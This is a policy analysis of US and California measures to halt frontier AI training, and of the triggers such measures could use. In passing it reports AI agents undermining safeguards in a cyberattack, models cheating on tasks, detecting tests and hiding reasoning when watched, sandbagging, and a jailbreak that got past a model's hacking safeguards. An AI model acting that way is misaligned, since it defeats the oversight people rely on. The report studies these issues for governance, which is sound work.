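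The US government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. These controls govern who may receive a technology, including foreign nationals inside the United States. They could force a company to remove some researchers from a project, but the company could keep training with an all-American staff.

The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, comes closer to providing a hard stop. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The law also lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials. A determined administration might use that power to claim a company's chips for other work, which would end any training run using them. This would be a novel use of a law meant to increase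 production, and the company would probably challenge it in court immediately.

Other powers apply only after something has gone wrong. Federal law makes it a crime to break into computers intentionally, but if an AI agent does so unprompted, prosecutors would struggle to show that any person intended it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete face-recognition models the company had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An American regulator can therefore have a trained model destroyed, but Everalbum was a small company that agreed to a settlement, and its offence was deceiving its users.

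States can also sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. A judge can order a company to stop breaking the law, and the order could cover its research systems. But it would come long after the attacks and would require the state to prove that OpenAI had broken an existing law.

Federal officials can therefore put considerable pressure on an AI company, and a company might pause a training run rather than challenge them. But officials have no dependable procedure for deciding that a run is too dangerous and ordering it to end, and the voluntary review that Trump set up in June does not provide one.

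### Why the AI Kill Switch Act would miss training

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would let the secretary of homeland security act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, gained unauthorised access to its own weights or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The secretary could also act if a system's unintended conduct caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

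This emergency stop is well designed in most respects. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, starting, if possible, with limits on access or computing power. The company would carry it out, and inspectors could check that it had. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but neither step would suspend it.

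Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests a system must meet for the bill to cover it. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million at normal cloud prices, which will eventually be true of any frontier model. The operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model still in training has no outside users and has earned nothing, so it fails the second test and the bill would not cover it.

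A newly released model might also fail the revenue test. If each model's revenue were counted separately, even a very successful one could remain outside the law until its second year, and by then the company would probably have replaced it several times. Officials could avoid this by treating a product such as ChatGPT as one technology and adding up the revenue of all its versions. That would cover new releases, but not an unreleased successor, because nobody outside the company can use it yet.

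The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This makes sense, since a company should be able to test whether a model will sabotage a shutdown without triggering a federal emergency. But the Hugging Face attack began in such a test. Lawyers could argue that it stopped being a test once the agents entered a real company's systems, but they would still have to address the fact that one of the models involved was unreleased. The bill therefore might not have applied to the attack, even though members of Congress wrote it in response.

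A small amendment would fix much of this. The bill could cover any company that has earned $500 million from AI and apply to every model the company is training or using. It could also limit the testing exception to incidents that stay inside the test.

### Bills that would reach development

The FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite strengths. It covers any company that "has trained, or initiated training of" a model above 10²⁶ operations, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so it would apply to a company as soon as the company began its first such run. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it.

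Besides imposing reporting duties, the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is the clearest power over training in any of the bills introduced in July. But the secretary could use it only against an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would learn a great deal under the bill but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies would have to report involve no harm. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, so a secretary who wanted to halt OpenAI's training would have had to argue that a much worse attack was imminent.

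The bill has changed since July. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the original version. By November Trahan was reworking it, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The government would learn how far a company had automated its research, but these additions would not limit that automation.

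The SAFE AI Act would allow a limit. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The outline includes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) consider the Act the strongest current federal bill. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, which would close much of the gap that Kwon and Casper describe.

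The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. Training compute is the most obvious input, so this could become a cap on training runs. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. If companies proposed their own limits on capabilities or inputs and the center could not reject generous ones, those limits would constrain them about as much as their safety frameworks do now.

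The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace, a leading company would release about eleven models in that time. The centre would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could shorten the delay for the few requirements that need little preparation, such as notifying the government before a large training run.

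The MONITOR Act, a Senate licensing bill from Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The company could still finish training the model and use it internally while it waited for a decision.

Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model. The firm published its summary on 5 November. By the end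 of the month, Amodei was calling for authorities to be able to block further training as well, which goes beyond the draft.

Under the draft, a judge would look at the damage a model could do rather than the damage it had already done. Baker Botts notes that no incident so far has caused damage on the scale the draft requires, so the government would be asking the judge to stop a valuable product based on a forecast.

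### A ban on superintelligence

A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would suspend advanced AI development, without waiting for a forecast or an incident, until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that could easily be modified to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

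A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The threat of prison may deter an executive who would be willing to risk $12 billion of shareholders' money.

This proposal reaches training more surely than any other, but its summary does not define the "advanced" development that would have to pause. The length of the pause is also uncertain. It would end only when the agency was "up and running" with clear rules, which would depend on how quickly a president appointed the agency's leaders and Congress funded it. Depending on their attitude toward AI companies, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or have the agency approve weak rules within weeks.

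Casar prefers a ban to a slowdown. When Amodei published his principles on 30 November, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to bring the bill back when the new Congress meets in January.

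### California's recommendations

On 18 November Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations from a panel of four experts. CalMatters reports that they would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The company would have the first chance to act because it can respond faster than the state. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down.

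The panel would also have outsiders test models throughout training and give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Length News. Developers would disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development, which officials could then measure and perhaps limit. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. To make auditors more independent, the state might assign them to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that invite them in.

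None of this is law. Legislators could begin introducing bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", which does not commit him to the cap. A company might respond to a state cap by moving the work to data centres in other states. This would be harder if the law applied to decisions made at a San Francisco headquarters.

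Congress could also override a state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that neither the SAFE AI Act nor the MONITOR Act would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would still override some state rules.

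### The chances of passage

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues put their new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable for an AI bill.

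Trump is a bigger obstacle, since he has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects it would be hard to win that many Republican votes without weakening the bill until it does little. He thinks measures that already have bipartisan support, possibly including kill switches, have a better chance, as do provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

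Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If he succeeds, the first federal power to shut down an AI system may not apply to models in training.

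## Can the stopping line be written in advance?

A law that halts training needs a trigger, and lawmakers have to choose it before anyone knows which runs will be dangerous. Ideally, inspectors could measure the trigger early, companies could not easily disguise it, and it would closely track the danger. Nobody has found a trigger that meets all three conditions. Computing power and spending are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, while estimates of the danger depend heavily on who makes them.

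### Training compute

Officials can know how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because the company has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. The company can file an estimate, which inspectors can later check against the chips' actual use. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. A line set at a high level of compute would also spare small developers, who cannot afford runs that large.

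The connection with capability loosens as researchers learn to do more with less. Suppose a law sets its line at 10²⁶ FLOP because a model needs about that much today to reach some worrying capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for the same capability after t years is:

10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

| | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
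|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, a company could train the model lawmakers had feared with a ninth or even a thirty-sixth of the compute, staying well below the stopping line. At the faster rate of decline, the compute needed would fall below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP notification threshold in about 15 months.

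Lawmakers could write a yearly reduction into the statute, but they would have to guess the rate. If they allowed for a threefold improvement a year and the real one was sixfold, the line would be four times too high after two years. If they lowered it too fast, it would cover companies far behind the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that this would spread a small staff of regulators over models that pose little danger. It also predicts that the most powerful models will outgrow any line drawn today. The leading companies' largest runs would therefore remain covered, and the gaps in coverage would be among smaller models and companies behind the leaders.

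A gap between training compute and capability appeared early, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. OpenAI had trained o1 through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Models of this kind also improve when they get more computing time for each question, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

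A company could also dispute which computation counts toward the line. If it planned to use 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to have an older model write practice examples and 0.8 × 10²⁶ to train a new model on them, the total would be above the line but the training alone would be below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about runs that fail and restart, models that keep learning after release, and models whose design an earlier AI system discovered. A regulator could answer each question, but the answers would need constant revision, and different states might answer differently.

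When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist compare this with the likely response to compute thresholds. They concluded that thresholds could help define which models a law covers but would not be enough by themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes them as one of the best tools available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, which is a more modest use than deciding which training runs to stop.

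### Measured capability

A capability test measures danger more directly, but its result depends on how the testers score it. In June 2026 METR estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

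If a law had ordered a stop at 40 hours, the same model would have been well below the line under the first scoring method and far above it under the other two. METR did not consider the figures robust, and no scoring method is obviously right. One reason to count a cheating attempt as a failure is that the model has not shown it can do the task. But someone worried about losing control of AI systems might find the cheating more alarming than the ability to do the task.

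The required success rate matters just as much. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the figure fell to under 4 hours at 80 per cent and under 5 minutes at 99 per cent. A business that wants to hand over its accounts would care about the 99 per cent figure. For hacking, 50 per cent may be more than enough, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

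A capability trigger also cannot prevent a run from starting, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Officials could require tests on the copies that developers save during training, but a model might cross the line after one test and before the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while it is still in training.

The tests can also miss problems that appear once people use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model built for very long tasks and saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and restored limited access.

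A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it somebody was reading. She adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

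Companies could add to the problem by training a model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested task to bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. A company that avoids testing would be harder to deal with. If a bad result can halt a valuable run, managers have a reason to order fewer tests, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about the risks.

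Finally, a capability trigger covers only dangers that someone knows how to measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities, for which OpenAI had mature tests. It put autonomous replication, sandbagging, and undermining safeguards in a separate group for further research. A year later, in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents did something close to undermining safeguards.

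### A common score for all companies

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure that would not depend on any particular task. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, and lower is better. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use it to compare their models and agree on limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he published OpenAI's scores to start the process.

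The scores are logarithms. If L is the log-perplexity and OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then e⁻ᴸ is the typical probability the model assigned to the text that came next.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

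One advantage of a perplexity limit over a test of skills is that developers watch this kind of score throughout pretraining, so they could halt a run as it approached the limit instead of discovering afterwards that the model had passed it.

But the steps between models are small. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only three percentage points apart in the table, and a different test text could easily move a score by more than that. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. Other companies have different code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify the figures. A company could also lower its score by training on material that resembles the test. A regulator could test every company's models on a secret text, but it would have to stop that text from leaking.

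Pachocki listed other weaknesses himself. Perplexity does not correspond directly to what a model can do, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so the measure would miss the kind of progress that a compute threshold missed in o1-mini.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity and other tests. To pass the first limit, a company would have to show that people could still monitor its models. They leave open who would enforce the limits, and they concede that interpreting the standards would take "some degree of judgment". No other developer had publicly agreed to Pachocki's plan when The Vanguard USA reported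 it.

### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide whom to regulate by a developer's spending rather than by any measurement of its models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can check this from accounts before a training run begins. Budgets also change more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers would need to revise the line less often.

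Supervising the whole company would also cover dangers that come from several models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but the two could be dangerous together. A rule about companies could also address poor protection of research secrets or a failure to vet staff, neither of which is a property of a model.

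However, a company's spending can show regulators whether to watch it, but not when it should stop. A leading developer spends above the $1 billion line all year, whether or not its current work is dangerous. If crossing the line triggered a stop, the company would have to shut down everything it was doing. The line makes more sense as a condition for other duties, such as applying for a licence before a large training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what those duties should be.

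A company near the line could move spending into another year, label research as product development or divide the work among affiliates. A law that counted related companies together would prevent the last. The more serious gap is that a newcomer could train a leading model for less than $1 billion, since building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A group that stole a finished model would need to spend almost nothing.

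### Four ways to slow the work down

Three of the four options that AI Futures Project published in August 2026 avoid the need to decide whether a particular run is dangerous.

| Option | What auditors would check, and when | How a company might evade it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause on improving frontier models | Whether all computing power serves outside customers, continuously | Disguise research as work for a customer | New ideas that researchers save for when the pause ends |
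| At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety work | How the company divides its chips, continuously | Call ordinary research safety work | Research on the remaining 5% |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use, as they work | Keep improving an old model under its original date | Danger from new models in other uses |
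| A limit on risk, for example 1% a month | Forecasts by outside assessors, before each period | Press the assessors for lower forecasts | Dangers that no assessor thought of |

A company would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from work done with the 25 per cent share, so any improvement it made to its models with those chips would also help its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research. AI Futures Project would start the share at 5 per cent and raise it once the system worked. At 5 per cent, little would be lost if a company spent the whole share on making models stronger. If the rules required too much openness, a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid giving it away.

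These minimum shares would slow progress without stopping it. In its modelling, the group assumes that the company could openly spend 5 per cent of its computing power on improving models, and that its safety work would improve them as much as spending another 5 per cent would. The group also accepts that fixed shares would gain most of the extra time early, when models are weaker, although time would be worth more later.

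The nine-month rule, by contrast, would have its largest effect if AI began to improve itself quickly. People who doubt this will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. At the recent median of 49 days between a leading company's releases, nine months would leave AI research assistants five or six releases behind. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave them one or two behind.

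A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when training ends. Companies keep adjusting models after release, and it is unclear whether each adjustment would restart the nine months. If small updates did not count, a company could make many of them and end up with a much stronger model that was still officially treated as the old one. But if every update counted, a minor security fix could put a model off limits for nine months.

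### A risk of one per cent a month

The group's preferred option is a direct limit on risk, but its example shows how much danger such a limit might allow. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month leaves a 99 per cent chance of getting through the month safely. Over a year, the chance of a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

The limit would also apply to each company separately. If the risks are independent, it would allow the three frontier companies that the group assumes a combined yearly risk of 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent, that AI systems permanently take control from humanity.

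AI Futures Project calls its 1 per cent limit enormously high and did not choose it as an acceptable level of risk. It points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Its example supposes that AI development at full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance of a takeover, and that careful regulation in the United States alone could reduce this to about 40 per cent. Three companies at 1 per cent a month would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months.

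Aviation regulators can also check their estimates against decades of flights and accidents. Nobody can do this for an AI takeover, which has never happened, so the result would depend on who made the forecasts. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 0.6 and 2.4 per cent, the average is 1.1 per cent and the company must stop. If the third assessor is replaced with one who agrees with the first, the average falls to 0.4 per cent and work continues. AI Futures Project would use the same assessors and weights for every company, which would make it harder to favour one company, but the government would still choose the assessors.

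All four options depend on auditors seeing what happens inside the company, so the auditors would need a legal right of access. Another reader noted that without this right, a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then become less helpful when an audit might lead to restrictions on training.

The restrictions also need a starting point. AI Futures Project is confident that they should apply by the time companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. This would be an awkward trigger for a statute because no company will ever face that exact choice, and the group fears that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it has reached this one.

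The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would also wait for a threshold. It proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and, once a company crosses that threshold, encouraging it to move chips and staff to safety work or new applications. This would interfere with less research than a general pause, but the institute leaves the thresholds for later analysis. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not sure the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and for now they prefer measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless.

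### Safety cases and who judges them

A law could also make the company prove that each run is safe enough, instead of setting a numerical line. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved in this direction on 28 September 2026, while the company's frontier training was on hold. It proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Every such run would trigger this requirement, and the difficult judgement would come when somebody reviewed the documents.

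Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had set out four kinds of argument that a developer might use:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The model could do so, but the controls around it are strong enough to prevent it.
- The model could get past the controls, but its behaviour shows that it would not try.
- Other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

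The first argument is the easiest to check, but a company can't keep using it as its models improve. OpenAI could not use it for Astra after concluding that the model could break into well-protected systems. It would have to use the second argument and show that the model could not leave its isolated environment or that monitors would catch it in time. The third is difficult to support with tests if the model can detect when it is being tested. Accepting the fourth means trusting one AI system's opinion of another, so somebody would first need to make a safety case for the adviser.

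OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they may not become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also describes the academic debate as nascent and argues for rethinking its foundations. A regulator that started reviewing safety cases next year would have few agreed examples of a good one.

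Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 described them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on that case.

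The individual vetoes improve on a system in which the chief executive could outvote everyone. A single doubtful scientist could stop a run, at least on paper. But that scientist works for OpenAI, probably owns shares in it, and would have to keep working with the colleagues whose project had just stopped. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the argument, but no veto. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. Any further check would again come from the company's own advisory group and board committee.

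Legislators could keep these documents but have someone else judge them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes requiring a safety case at fixed checkpoints and having Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. The proposal is for a single national project, where no rival company would benefit from a refusal. A board that supervised several competitors would also have to protect their secrets and treat them consistently.

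Such a board would need enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed framework that required a government evaluation before release but let the company go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, a staff shortage would hold up safe runs along with dangerous ones.

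The board's workload looks manageable, but qualified staff are scarce. The institute counts roughly five frontier companies. If each submitted one case every 49 days, the board would receive about 37 a year, and four or five teams could handle them if each case took a team six weeks. People who can judge a frontier training run are well paid, and most already work for the companies that would submit the cases.

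### When a false alarm is worth it

Any trigger based on testing will stop some safe runs. Suppose companies carry out 100 large runs, 2 of them dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous runs but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Flagged and stopped | Allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dangerous runs | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 98 safe runs | 9.8 | 88.2 |

On average, the test leads to 11.4 stops, of which 9.8, or about 86 per cent, are mistakes, even though it classifies about 90 per cent of all runs correctly. Safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on safe runs causes more stops than a high detection rate on dangerous ones. A regulator with this record would look incompetent, and companies would surely criticise it for the mistaken stops.

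The stops may still be worth it. With c again standing for the cost of stopping a safe run and h for the cost of missing a dangerous one, the test does more good than harm if:

1.6h > 9.8c

So h must be more than about 6 times c. If a two-week stop costs a company $100 million, the test is worthwhile when a dangerous run would do more than about $610 million of damage, which is below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage in California's law. If every stop lasted six months at the same daily cost, the damage would have to exceed about $8 billion. A regulator can therefore accept many more false alarms if each stop is short.

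The result also depends on the test continuing to work. If half of the dangerous models it would have caught recognised the test and behaved well, it would catch only 40 per cent of dangerous models. About 92 per cent of the stops would then be mistakes, and h would have to be more than 12 times c. If 20 in every 100 runs were dangerous, only a third of the stops would be mistaken, even at that lower catch rate.

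OpenAI already accepts this kind of trade-off with its 30-minute rule for serious alerts. An unnecessary pause of a few hours does the company little harm. The monitoring is a greater burden because it adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security.

A regulator could similarly order a short hold after the first test and a long stop only if a second test gave the same result. In the example, two equally accurate and independent tests reduce the number of long stops from 11.4 to about 2.3, and the share that are mistaken from 86 to 43 per cent. However, the average number of dangerous runs that get through rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The second test would have to work differently from the first, perhaps by examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers, because a model that recognised one test would probably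 recognise another like it.

Lawmakers could use compute in the same way. If crossing the line meant only a brief hold while the company filed a safety case, a mistake would delay a safe developer by a few weeks at most, so the line could be set much lower than if crossing it halted the run outright. A line at 10²⁵ FLOP would still cover the feared model after two years if efficiency improved threefold each year, but not if it improved sixfold each year.

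## Have governments used stop powers well?

Even a well-chosen trigger achieves little if officials ignore it, act on weak evidence or use their power against a company they dislike. The closest case in AI is a June 2026 US order that kept two of Anthropic's models from their users for almost three weeks. Regulators of medicines, banks and aircraft have been stopping companies for decades. Some of those stops worked, while others came too late.

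### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

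On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to have a licence before supplying either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The company could not separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was testing the connection about once a minute, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

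Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience but did not explain what made these two models such a risk.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models for this reason across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It added that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through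 a fair and transparent process set by statute.

Anthropic's later tests supported its case. All eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If Chinese users already had a domestic model that could do this, keeping Fable 5 from them would have done little to reduce this particular danger. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the order lifted, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift it. Officials have published no evidence of their own.

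The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials said the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns. That could be true even if the jailbreak was trivial. It would be a reason to demand better cooperation, but a poor reason to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

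On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, reserving the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models", a term that covers models in which nobody had yet found a problem.

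Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99 per cent of the time, but blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

As a hard stop, the order had an authority and an effective means of enforcement, but no published trigger and no rule for lifting it. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about both omissions on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their questions included whether the department had measured every company's models against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide.

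In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require it for a letter of this kind. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". But when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026).

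The episode is good evidence that a government can act within hours, and that a rich company will comply even when it thinks the order is wrong. It is much weaker evidence that a government can stop a training run. Lutnick restricted access to two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train others, although its foreign employees could not use the two models for a fortnight. Compliance was also easy to verify, because anyone with an account could check that Fable 5 was no longer available. If Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to halt a training run, only people inside the company or its data centres could have confirmed that it had complied.

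### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

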